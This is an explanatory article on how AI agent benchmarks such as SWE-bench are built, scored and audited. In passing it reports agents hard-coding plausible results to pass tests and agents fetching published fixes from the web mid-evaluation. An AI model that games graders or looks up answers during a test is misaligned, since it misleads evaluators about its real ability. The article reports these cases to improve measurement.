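# Benchmarks for AI agents in software engineering, data science, mathematics and digital assistance: SWE-bench, DS-1000, MATH and AppWorld compared

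## What a benchmark score for an AI agent is made of

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Among public benchmarks, SWE-bench tests whether a system can repair software, DS-1000 tests whether it can write short pieces of data-analysis code, MATH tests whether it can solve competition mathematics problems, and AppWorld tests whether it can do everyday tasks across apps such as email and payments. AI developers publish scores on tests like these when they release a model, and companies use them to decide which model to deploy.

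Benchmarks increasingly test agents. An agent is a language model running in a loop inside software that lets it take actions, such as running a command or calling an app, and shows it the results. This software, called the scaffold or, in many papers, the harness, consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control loop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, describes evaluating an agent as evaluating the scaffold and the model together. This combination is the main reason agent scores are hard to interpret.

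### One task, from prompt to verdict

Suppose a researcher builds a benchmark task from a user's report that a Python library's date parser crashes on an empty string. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, divide such a task into four parts: an instruction, an environment, a reference solution and a grading script. The instruction is the bug report. The environment is a copy of the library from before the fix, inside a sandbox, an isolated space (usually a container) where the agent's commands can't affect anything outside. The reference solution is the change that the library's developers eventually made. In SWE-bench this is called the gold patch, and the agent should never see it.

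The scaffold begins by sending the model a prompt with general instructions, a list of tools and the bug report. The model replies with text that includes a request for an action, such as a search for the word "parse". The scaffold runs the search in the sandbox, appends the result to the conversation and sends the full conversation back to the model. Each round is a step, and a hard task can take more than a hundred. The model opens files, edits one, runs the tests and edits again if they fail. The run ends when the model signals that the job is finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or text, and its changes to the code become its submission.

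The grader is the program that decides whether the submission counts as correct. In this case it runs the library's tests, and the submission passes only if the tests that exposed the bug now succeed and the tests that already succeeded still do. The agent's own account of its work does not affect the result. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, and the grader should check the database for the reservation. A trial is one attempt at one task. The pass rate is the share of tasks whose submissions the grader accepts, with one trial per task unless the evaluator states otherwise.

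### The four benchmarks

| Benchmark | Task | Output | Grader | Number of tasks | Several steps of interaction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Fix a reported problem in a Python project | A change to the project's code | Runs the project's tests | 2,294; 500 in SWE-bench Verified | Yes, in practice |
| DS-1000 | Complete a short data-analysis script | A few lines of Python | Runs the code on test cases; for some problems also checks which functions it uses | 1,000 | No |
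| MATH | Solve a competition problem | A final answer | Compares it with the reference answer | 5,000 in the test split; 500 in MATH-500 | No |
| AppWorld | Carry out a request across simulated apps | Changes to the apps' data, sometimes an answer | Checks the final state of the data | 750 | Yes |

DS-1000 and MATH were built to test models that receive one prompt and give one reply, with no environment to act in. They became agent tests only later, when researchers gave agents tools such as a Python interpreter and set them the same problems. The grading did not change, so an answer earns the same credit whether a model without tools gave it in one reply or an agent reached it after ten rounds of running code. Those are rather different achievements, so a table that puts both kinds of score in one column should label which is which.

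In the table, a split is a fixed division of a benchmark into training, development and test tasks, while a subset is a selection of tasks that people report results on in place of the whole benchmark. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks left after human reviewers filtered out those with ambiguous specifications or broken tests, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design.

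### What a score belongs to

A pass rate of 80% measures one model with a particular scaffold, task subset, sandbox, budget and grader. Changing any of these can change the pass rate.

The subset of tasks is the easiest part of a score to overlook. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) separated the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that human annotators had rated hardest from the rest. Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, passed 79% of the easier tasks and about 40% of the hard ones in the same scaffold. Claude Opus 5.5 passed more than 93% of the easier tasks in every scaffold they tried. That is close to saturation, where leading models score so near the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates them. Subsets can also shrink by accident. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 Verified tasks because of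 infrastructure problems.

Researchers disagree about how much the scaffold matters. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports a much larger gap for the coding model Devstral-2, which averaged 63.5% in a minimal scaffold and 34.9% in another. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites similar evidence to argue that the scaffold often determines performance more than the model does when models of similar strength attempt long tasks. One of its examples is SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench. The scores of six leading models differed by at most 4.9 points in a shared scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points by moving to a different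 one.

Two experiments from October 2026 suggest instead that the choice of scaffold usually has little effect on outcomes, at least for recent models in mature scaffolds. Liu and Han ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds, then ran the same combinations again with nothing changed. At the median, a plain rerun reversed the verdict on 13% of the 45 hard tasks. Swapping the scaffold also reversed 13%, and swapping the model reversed 26%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a test of three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks, where the choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of scaffold 0.3%. A particular model and scaffold may still be a bad match. In Liu and Han's runs, a scaffold called OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the easier tasks, but led one of them by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard ones.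 So no one can correct a score for the scaffold by adding or subtracting a standard number of points.

The Qwen deficit seems to come from budget, meaning the limits on text, time, steps and attempts. OpenCode does not ask a model to continue a reply that has hit the length limit. On the easier tasks, 34 of its trials ended that way, and 33 of those failed. Raising the limit recovered some passes, but too few to rule out chance. Scores also depend on how many attempts are allowed and how many must succeed. Bjarnason and colleagues measured one agent at 34.4% with a single try per task, 52.9% when one success in five tries was enough, and 15.5% when all five had to succeed. However, a larger budget doesn't reliably help. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared higher and lower settings for how much a model reasons before it answers, and found that the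 higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

An agent's score depends even on how much memory its sandbox has. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one model in one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and varying only the computing resources. The pass rate was 6 points higher with no resource limits than with strict ones, partly because some agents start by installing large software libraries, and under a tight limit the system kills the container before they write any of the solution. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

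### Three ways a score can mislead

The differences described so far come from legitimate variation in test conditions. A score can also misrepresent what it is meant to measure, in three separate ways.

A faulty grader may fail a right answer (false rejection) or pass a wrong one (false acceptance). In ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific data-analysis problems, Tu and colleagues found a task that asked for drugs in a chemical notation while the grading script searched for their names, so an agent that followed the instruction would fail. As an example of false acceptance, Kapoor and colleagues saw agents write plausible-looking results straight into their code to get past the tests. Such faults seem to be common. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI auditor inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It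 reported a major fault in the instruction, the environment or the grading in 25.7% of them, with lower rates in coding (14.1%) and mathematics (13.2%). The auditor raises some false alarms, so these figures are rough.

Contamination is exposure of a model to test tasks or their answers during training. A contaminated model may recall a solution instead of working it out. Reworded test questions can also contaminate a model. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on them raised a small model to the level of GPT-4. The usual searches for overlapping text miss rewordings.

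Retrieval during evaluation happens after training, when the agent finds the published answer while taking the test, either on the web or in files left in its environment. Some authors call this search-time contamination, but that name blurs a useful distinction between retrieval and contamination. Contamination is settled once training ends, and a benchmark's designers can prevent the most direct kind by keeping the tasks private. Angulo and colleagues point out that retrieval is a property of one run. A model that never saw a task in training can still look up the answer during a run, and another run of the same model without network access can be clean. Evaluators can address retrieval by isolating the agent and reading the transcript, the full record of what it did.

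How much looking up answers inflates a score depends on where the answers are. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report inflation of up to 4% on medical and scientific question sets, where the agents they studied found an explicit answer only some of the time. SWE-bench is more exposed because each fix is in a public code repository. When Liu and Han first let their agents use the web, those running DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 71% of trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access, so it is unknown how many extra passes the lookups produced.

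### How much of a score is chance

An agent's score varies between runs even if the grader is sound and nothing has leaked. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agent configurations ten times on SWE-bench Verified, and the best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied when the models were set to pick the most likely next word every time, which in theory removes the randomness.

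There is a second source of chance, which reruns can't reveal: the benchmark's authors could have ended up with a different 500 tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible ones. For a test that marks each task pass or fail, the standard error of the pass rate is then

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the pass rate and n the number of tasks. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For an agent that passes 80% of 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.0179, or about 1.8 points, and the interval is 80% plus or minus about 3.5 points. With 50 tasks and the same 80%, the standard error is 5.7 points and the interval stretches about 11 points either way, from 69% to 91%.

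The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. SWE-bench Verified draws on only twelve code repositories, and an agent that copes badly with one repository may fail many of its tasks together, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the formula gives. The interval also doesn't cover any of the three faults above. A leaked answer, for example, pushes a score in one direction, and adding more tasks of the same kind won't average out this bias.

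When two agents have worked on the same tasks, comparing only their totals wastes information. If agent A passes 400 of 500 tasks and agent B passes 415, their scores are 80% and 83%. Treating these as results from two unrelated exams gives a standard error of √(SE_A² + SE_B²) for the difference, or about 2.5 points. The 95% interval around B's 3-point lead then extends nearly 5 points in each direction, so the lead could easily be luck.

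But both agents attempted the same 500 tasks, so their results can be compared task by task. Suppose they got the same verdict on 455 tasks, and of the other 45, B alone passed 30 and A alone passed 15. Only those 45 tasks help show which agent is better, and two equally good agents would split them at least this unevenly only about 4% of the time. Miller's version of the calculation scores each task +1 if only B passed it, −1 if only A did, and 0 otherwise, then computes the standard error from those 500 scores. Here it is 1.3 points, so the interval around B's 3-point lead shrinks to about 2.6 points either way and no longer includes zero. If the agents had disagreed on 125 tasks, with B alone passing 70 and A alone passing 55, the same lead would have been very weak evidence that B is better.

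Pairing works because tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. In the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* experiment, the task explained 32% of the variation in outcomes, more than ten times as much as the model did, and comparing models task by task removes that part. The gain for a typical pair of models is smaller than in the invented example. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared models in pairs across many benchmarks and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of a single score. At 80% on 500 tasks, a lead would then have to exceed about 3.5 points, compared with 5 without pairing. Averaging several runs per task lowers this threshold further.

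Even a paired test is weak on a small subset of tasks. Liu and Han calculate that with 445 tasks it detects a true difference of about 5 points 80% of the time, while with 45 tasks it detects a 13-point difference only about half the time. Pairing also requires a list of which tasks each agent passed, so a reader who has only two totals from a leaderboard has to use the wider interval.

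## SWE-bench: how GitHub issues become test tasks, and how its subsets were chosen

SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Each project there has a repository, which holds its files and their history. Users report bugs or request features by opening an issue. Developers propose edits to the code by submitting a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. A merged pull request that fixes an issue supplies most of what a benchmark task needs: a description of the problem, the code from before the fix, a solution the maintainers accepted, and often new tests.

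### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular open-source Python projects to build *SWE-bench*. They kept a pull request as a candidate only if the maintainers had merged it, its text linked to an issue (with a phrase such as "fixes #24"), and it changed at least one test file. That left 11,407 candidates.

A script then split each candidate's edits into a test patch, which contains the edits to files with a word like "test" in their path, and a gold patch, which contains all the others. The problem statement consists of the issue's text and any comments posted before the developer made the first commit for the fix. Later comments are left out because they might give away the solution.

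The last filter required running the code. For each release version of each project, the researchers built an environment by hand with the right Python version and supporting libraries. They ran the test files twice, first with only the test patch applied and then with the gold patch as well. Comparing the runs identifies the two groups of tests used to judge every SWE-bench submission. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the fix and succeed after it, so they check whether a submission solves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests succeed both times, so they check that a submission hasn't broken something else.

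Jimenez and colleagues dropped candidates that would not install or run, or that had no fail-to-pass test. They also dropped candidates whose first run produced errors suggesting that the tests call a function that only the fix introduces, since nobody could guess the function's name. This left 2,294 tasks, about one for every 40 pull requests.

The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests, but about 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test to check whether the agent has solved the issue. The median gold patch, or reference fix, changes about 15 lines in one function, in a project of roughly 400,000 lines. A few very large patches raise the average to 33 lines.

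### One task from issue to verdict

Sphinx is a program that generates documentation from source code. In the task sphinx-8713, a user reports that a Sphinx extension formats the "Other Parameters" section wrongly when the napoleon_use_param setting is on. The user includes examples that reproduce the error and points to the code probably responsible.

Jimenez and colleagues gave this issue to SWE-Llama, an open model that they had trained on similar pull requests. The model had no tools and could reply only once. To make the job easier, they included the full contents of the files that the gold patch edits, which brought the prompt to 1,558 lines. SWE-Llama edited the right function but wrote the new code as if the setting were always on. The human developer's version checks the setting first, as the neighbouring function for ordinary parameters already did.

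The grader restores the repository to its state before the fix, installs it, applies the test patch, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. If a patch is badly formatted, the grader tries to repair it, and the submission scores zero if that fails. One of the Sphinx tests generates documentation with the setting off and compares it with the expected text. The model's version did not match, so the task counted as failed.

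A patch must pass every test in both groups, so one that works only when the setting is on scores zero, just as an empty patch would.

### Lite: 300 tasks with small fixes

Running all 2,294 tasks is slow and expensive, so the maintainers of the benchmark also released SWE-bench Lite. The SWE-bench website lists the rules they used to choose it. They removed a task if:

- the issue contains an image, an external link, or a reference to a specific commit (a saved change) or to another issue or pull request;
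- the problem statement has fewer than 40 words;
- the gold patch edits more than one file, has more than three separate blocks of changes, or creates or deletes a file;
- the tests check error messages.

From what remained they sampled 300 test tasks and 23 development tasks, which cover 11 of the 12 projects.

The website also describes Lite as preserving the difficulty spectrum of the full benchmark. That is hard to reconcile with Lite's selection rules, which exclude every fix that touches more than one file, since fixes in the full benchmark touch 1.7 files on average. Early models scored higher on Lite. Claude 2 scored 3.0% on Lite and 2.0% on the full benchmark, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 2.7% and 1.3%. By August 2024 the leading agents had reached 43% on Lite and 20% on the full benchmark, although these were not necessarily the same agents. An agent's Lite score is therefore likely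 to be higher than its score on the full benchmark, and there is no fixed factor for converting one to the other.

### Verified: 500 tasks that reviewers judged fair

A task can satisfy all of Lite's mechanical rules and still be impossible. OpenAI was using SWE-bench to track how much its models could do on their own, and it worried that impossible tasks were making them look weaker than they were. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company worked with the benchmark's creators and 93 Python developers to review 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks, chosen at random.

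Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on both how underspecified the issue was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject a valid solution. The review removed a task if any developer gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or flagged another major problem. By this standard, 38.3% of the tasks had underspecified issues and 61.1% had unfair tests. In one scikit-learn task, for example, the tests require a warning whose exact wording appears nowhere in the issue. In all, the review removed 68.3% of the tasks.

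For example, the reviewers kept a task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, in which a user reports that a function crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The fail-to-pass test calls the function on that same input and checks the result.

The percentages imply that about 540 tasks remained. OpenAI kept as many as possible of the tasks that reviewers thought would take a human more than an hour, then sampled from the others at random to reach 500. This step dropped only about 40 tasks, so it can't have changed the difficulty of the set much.

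After the full review, GPT-4o's score in a scaffold called Agentless rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Verified has fewer long tasks. The reviewers estimated that 9% of its tasks would take over an hour, compared with 22% in the original. A rough calculation suggests that this difference explains little of the increase. If GPT-4o had never passed a long task, its 16% would have come entirely from the 78% of tasks that were shorter, a pass rate of about 21% on those. Raising the share of shorter tasks to 91% would lift the total only to about 19%.

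The rest of the rise must come from differences among tasks of similar length. OpenAI found that scores rose within individual difficulty bands, most clearly in the two easiest, as expected if the review had removed impossible tasks from every band. Some removed tasks were probably feasible but vague, since one strict reviewer out of three could veto a task, and OpenAI calls the filter overzealous. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that the remaining tasks are a biased sample of programming work, in which someone has already written the problem down clearly.

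### Nearly half of Verified is Django

The 12 projects contribute unequal numbers of tasks, and the imbalance grew as filters were applied. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 231 of the 500 Verified tasks. SymPy supplies 75, and Flask, another web framework, supplies one.

| Project | Pull requests collected | Candidates | Full SWE-bench | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 16,914 (18%) | 2,880 (25%) | 850 (37%) | 231 (46%) |
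| SymPy | 11,928 (13%) | 1,897 (17%) | 386 (17%) | 75 (15%) |
| Sphinx | 4,931 (5%) | 645 (6%) | 187 (8%) | 44 (9%) |
| matplotlib | 16,545 (18%) | 1,057 (9%) | 184 (8%) | 34 (7%) |
| scikit-learn | 15,159 (16%) | 1,169 (10%) | 229 (10%) | 32 (6%) |
| Seven others | 27,662 (30%) | 3,759 (33%) | 458 (20%) | 84 (17%) |
| Total | 93,139 | 11,407 | 2,294 | 500 |

Django and the plotting library matplotlib started with almost the same number of pull requests, but Django ended with nearly seven times as many Verified tasks. The difference is a by-product of filters that favour projects whose developers link their fixes to issues, submit tests with them and describe problems clearly.

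The imbalance between projects affects the overall score. If an agent's pass rate on Django rises by 10 points, its Verified score rises by 4.6 points. The same improvement on all seven smaller projects adds 1.7 points. A study that uses only Django and SymPy still covers 61% of Verified's tasks, but it tests agents on only two kinds of software. Models have probably also seen a lot of Django's public code in training.

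Most of the tasks are also short. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) gives the reviewers' time estimates for the 500 tasks: 194 under 15 minutes, 261 between 15 minutes and an hour, 42 between one and four hours, and 3 above four hours. Brand and Denain report that the average gold patch changes 5 lines in the first group, 14 in the second and 50 in the third. Weighted by the number of tasks, these averages come to about 14 lines, less than half the average for the full benchmark. Brand and Denain also cite an Amazon analysis that classed 87% of the tasks as bug fixes and 9% as feature requests.

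The time estimates are guesses at how long an experienced engineer who already knows the project would need, and they may be too low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had engineers do four of the tasks rated under 15 minutes, and the tasks took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the scale, and it is unclear how well those engineers knew the code. The estimates do rise with the size of the gold patch, so they are more useful for ranking tasks than for measuring how many hours of human work an agent can replace.

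### Verified Mini: two projects out of twelve

Verified Mini has 50 tasks, and published descriptions differ on how they were chosen. The leaderboard page *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard that Kapoor and colleagues run, describes the tasks as a random subset of Verified, from 12 repositories. *SWE-bench_Verified_mini*, a documentation page for the EvalScope evaluation toolkit, describes them as carefully selected to match the full set.

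Mini's 50 tasks were selected deliberately. *SWE-Replay* (2026), a paper on reusing agents' earlier attempts, lists them all in an appendix, 25 from Django and 25 from Sphinx. These two projects supply 55% of Verified, so the chance that 50 tasks drawn at random would include none from the other ten projects is less than one in a trillion. According to *SWE-Replay*, Mini roughly matches Verified in difficulty, test pass rate and the performance of past systems, but needs 5 GB of storage instead of 130 GB. The tasks were probably limited to two projects to save storage, because fewer projects mean fewer environments to keep.

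Mini matches Verified in average difficulty but has a different mix of projects. Sphinx accounts for half of Mini's tasks and 9% of Verified's. Mini has no symbolic mathematics, plotting or machine learning code, so a model that is unusually good or bad at those would get a misleading score.

With only fifty tasks, luck can also change a score considerably. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, three runs from 2025 tied at 54%, or 27 tasks each. OpenAI's o4-mini on its low reasoning setting cost $259, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on high cost $389, and Claude Opus 4.1 on high cost $1,600. (Actual bills could be lower, because these figures leave out the discounts that providers give for repeated text.) The 95% interval around 54% on 50 tasks extends about 14 points either way, so the three models could differ a good deal in ability, and the extra $1,300 or more spent on the most expensive run was not necessarily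 wasted. Two runs of the same agent using Claude Opus 4.1 without the high setting, which the leaderboard combines into one entry, scored 54% and 68%.

Larger gaps on the leaderboard are more informative. The best run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on high with the SWE-agent scaffold, reached 72% for $464. Kapoor and colleagues compared SWE-agent, which was built for this kind of task, with their own general-purpose scaffold. SWE-agent did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on Mini. The leaderboard has two scores for o4-mini on low, 54% and 6%, and the gap is presumably due to the difference in scaffold.

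### From 2% to 95%

Jimenez and colleagues produced the first SWE-bench scores without using agents. They used keyword search to pick files from the repository, put as many as would fit into one prompt, and asked the model for a patch in a single reply. Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96% of the tasks. The search was part of the problem. At one of the prompt lengths they tried, it found none of the files that the gold patch edits for almost half of the tasks. Even when given the right files, Claude 2 solved only 4.8%.

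Agents could look for the files themselves, run code and try again. By August 2024, the top score on the full benchmark was 20%. Attention moved that month to Verified, on which GPT-4o scored 33.2%. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 70.2% on Verified with a custom scaffold. The highest published scores cited here are from June 2026, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two new models appeared. R&D World (2026), a trade publication, lists the card's figures as 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 88.6% for the older Claude Opus 4.8.

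Developers choose their own set-ups for measuring such scores. To compare models under equal conditions, the SWE-bench maintainers run a separate "bash-only" leaderboard on the same 500 tasks. Every model on it uses mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop in which the model can type commands into a shell (a text interface for controlling a computer) and read the results. Vals AI, a company that tests models, took the same approach before it archived its version of the benchmark.

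The programmer Willison (2026) reported new bash-only results in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8%, Gemini 3 Flash and the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 both scored 75.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.6%, and GPT-5.2 scored 72.8%. The top four were within six tasks of one another, too close to rank with any confidence.

Both the models and the test conditions changed between the 76.8% score in February and the 95.5% score in June, so the difference does not measure four months of progress. Results for older models show how much the conditions alone can change a score. According to Brand and Denain, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 70.2% fell to 62.3% without its custom scaffold. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for its R1-0528 model in Agentless, but the same model scored 33% in the set-up Epoch AI was using at the time, where some models often failed to call the tools correctly.

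Testing every model in the same scaffold removes one unfair advantage but can introduce another, because the scaffold may suit some models better than others. Zhao and colleagues ran three small open models in six scaffolds on 100 Verified tasks. In mini-SWE-agent, GLM-4.7-Flash passed 49 tasks and Devstral-Small passed 22. In OpenHands, whose maintainers had helped to develop Devstral-Small, Devstral-Small passed 54 and GLM-4.7-Flash passed 42. Qwen3-Coder-Next had the largest gap between scaffolds, passing 63 tasks in OpenHands and 19 in AutoCodeRover. Frontier models seem to be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. Still, a bash-only score measures how well a model works with a bare shell, and a company that plans to use a different scaffold may find that a different model is best.

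Even the common scaffold changes over time. Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent extracted commands from the model's text, while version 2 has models request them through a tool-calling interface. The maintainers warn that scores from the two versions may not be comparable. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that scores rose significantly after it upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026.

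Epoch AI also runs only 484 of the 500 tasks. The other 16 don't run reliably on its systems, for instance because their tests need network access, which it blocks to prevent cheating. OpenAI used only 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though later Anthropic releases used all 500. Leaving out a few tasks seems to have little effect on scores in ordinary cases. Epoch AI calculates that dropping its 16 tasks would move GPT-5 mini's bash-only score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

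In the worst case, a model that passed all 484 tasks but would have failed the other 16 would score 3.2 points too high. An error of that size hardly mattered when leading models scored 60%. A model at 95.5% fails only about 23 of the 500 tasks, so the choice of which tasks to run could now affect scores by more than the differences between leading models.

Some developers have stopped reporting Verified results. In February 2026, OpenAI explained its decision in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* and recommended the harder SWE-bench Pro instead. Epoch AI now labels Verified "Flawed". The coding-agent company Cognition released a model in November 2026, and the table of coding results in its *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) compares eight models on five benchmarks, none of which is Verified.

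## The audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

In the six months before OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. Such slow progress can mean that models have reached their limit, or that the remaining tasks can't be solved as written. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's attempt to find out which. It also gives evidence that models had memorised some tasks, but the faults its reviewers found in the tasks would matter even if no model had seen the benchmark.

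### The tasks that o3 could not reliably solve

OpenAI ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. They concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had flaws serious enough to make the tasks extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for the most capable model or person.

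The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was overly narrow tests, which accept only one of several correct ways to do what the issue asks. In one example from pylint, a program that checks Python code, a user complains that the diagram-drawing tool ignores type hints, the notes in Python code that specify what kind of value a variable should hold. The developer who fixed this put part of the new code in a function called get_annotation. The test file begins by importing that function, but the issue never mentions its name. If an agent writes the same logic under another name, Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file, and the submission fails.

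Another 18.8% of the audited tasks had tests that were too wide, meaning they check for things the issue doesn't ask for. In one SymPy task, a function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a (mod p) misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The developer's pull request fixed this along with two other issues about the same function. The tests cover all three issues, but the agent sees only the one about zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

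These percentages correspond to 49, 26 and 7 tasks, or 82 of the full 500 (16.4%). Not all of these tasks were impossible. An agent that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, but Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% four months later. That is about 475 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82.

A score above 84% can't come only from skill at solving issues as written. The model may have recalled the missing details from training, found them during the test, worked them out from the surrounding code or guessed them. OpenAI allows that some models might come up with a function like get_annotation unprompted. The reviewers may also have been too pessimistic about some tasks. A task that o3 solved in ten of its 64 runs would count as inconsistently solved, although it is clearly possible. Such a score is therefore not proof of memorisation or cheating, but the last 16 points are a poor measure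 of skill at repairing software.

The audit also left out the other 362 tasks. Some of those may have equally narrow tests that o3 passed because its code happened to match the original developer's choices.

### Why estimates range from 5% to 23%

Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated for Epoch AI that only 5% to 10% of Verified tasks were flawed. They started from 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard submissions had solved, inspected 40 of them and judged 14 to be invalid. Applying that 35% rate to all 85 tasks gives about 6% of the benchmark. Including tasks that only one or two submissions had solved, at the same rate, gives about 10%.

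OpenAI started from a larger pool, but this explains only part of the difference. At a 35% rate, its 138 tasks would include about 48 flawed ones, just under 10% of the benchmark. The rest arises because OpenAI's reviewers found flaws at a higher rate, even though their pool included tasks that o3 had sometimes solved. Chance could explain some of this, since the 95% interval around 14 out of 40 is about 22% to 50%. OpenAI's reviewers may also have been more thorough, with at least six people on each task, or quicker to call something a flaw.

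Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, flagged 117 Verified tasks, or 23%, a still higher figure for over-strict tests alone. They used two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, as judges. Each judge read the task description and the tests, then decided whether the tests would reject any reasonable correct fix. A task was flagged only if both judges thought the tests would. On tasks whose status was already known, the pair caught 89% of the over-strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

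This figure is higher partly because the judges examined all 500 tasks, and partly because a task counts as flawed if its tests would reject even one reasonable fix. In one flagged Django task, for example, a date field crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the repaired code to return the text "0-0-0". A fix that returns whatever the user typed, as Django already does for other invalid dates, also stops the crash but fails the test. Submissions can still pass many flagged tasks. The 30 best leaderboard submissions passed 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the other tasks.

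Aggarwal and Hu then checked whether the strict tests had been rejecting good patches. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the excess requirements and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed on flagged tasks, of which 61% now passed. Loosening any test will let more patches through, so they also made the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged. Only 29% of the failed patches on those tasks then passed.

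If every newly accepted patch were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points. The true gain is probably smaller. One of the loosened tests accepts any absolute file path that names pylint, so a patch that returned a wrong path would pass. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, so its edits are not an independent check on its verdicts.

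### Wrong patches that pass

Narrow and wide tests make scores too low, while weak tests make them too high. Several groups have found weak tests in SWE-bench Verified by writing stronger ones.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests and ran them on both the gold patch and the agents' accepted patches. When the results differed, two of the researchers reviewed the case by hand. In one task from SWE-bench Lite, a curve-fitting function must handle missing x and y values. The original test deletes both values from the same rows. An IBM agent's patch passed this test but crashed when only an x value was missing.

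The new tests showed that 26 Verified tasks had inadequate tests, and that 92 of the 584 patches accepted on those tasks were wrong. Yu and colleagues also found a bug in the grader, which often mistook other text in the test log for test names. The bug affected 54% of Verified tasks, and fixing it exposed 79 wrong patches. In total they found 169 wrongly accepted patches among the submissions of 45 agents, an average of fewer than four each. The leading agent's score fell from 55.0% to 53.6%. GPT-4o was a fairly weak test writer by later standards, and the method works only on tasks that at least one agent has passed, so these numbers are best read as a minimum.

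Part of the problem is that the grader runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran every test file in each repository on the patches that the grader had accepted from three agents, and on average 7.8% of the patches failed. The researchers then generated tests designed to reveal differences from the gold patch, and 29.6% of the accepted patches behaved differently from it. Such patches can still be correct, but the researchers inspected 77 of them and were certain that 28.6% were incorrect. They estimate that weak tests had raised the three agents' scores by about 6 points.

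The largest estimate comes from Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*. They had GPT-5 write plausible patches that contained a deliberate mistake, and then write tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 previously accepted patches from the top 30 submissions, or about one in five. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

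Stronger tests can easily become too strict. The researchers inspected their new tests and found 53 tasks where the tests required details specific to the gold patch. After they corrected those tests, the average drop across the 30 submissions was 14.6 points. When they instead left the 53 tasks unchanged, the drop was 11.2 points.

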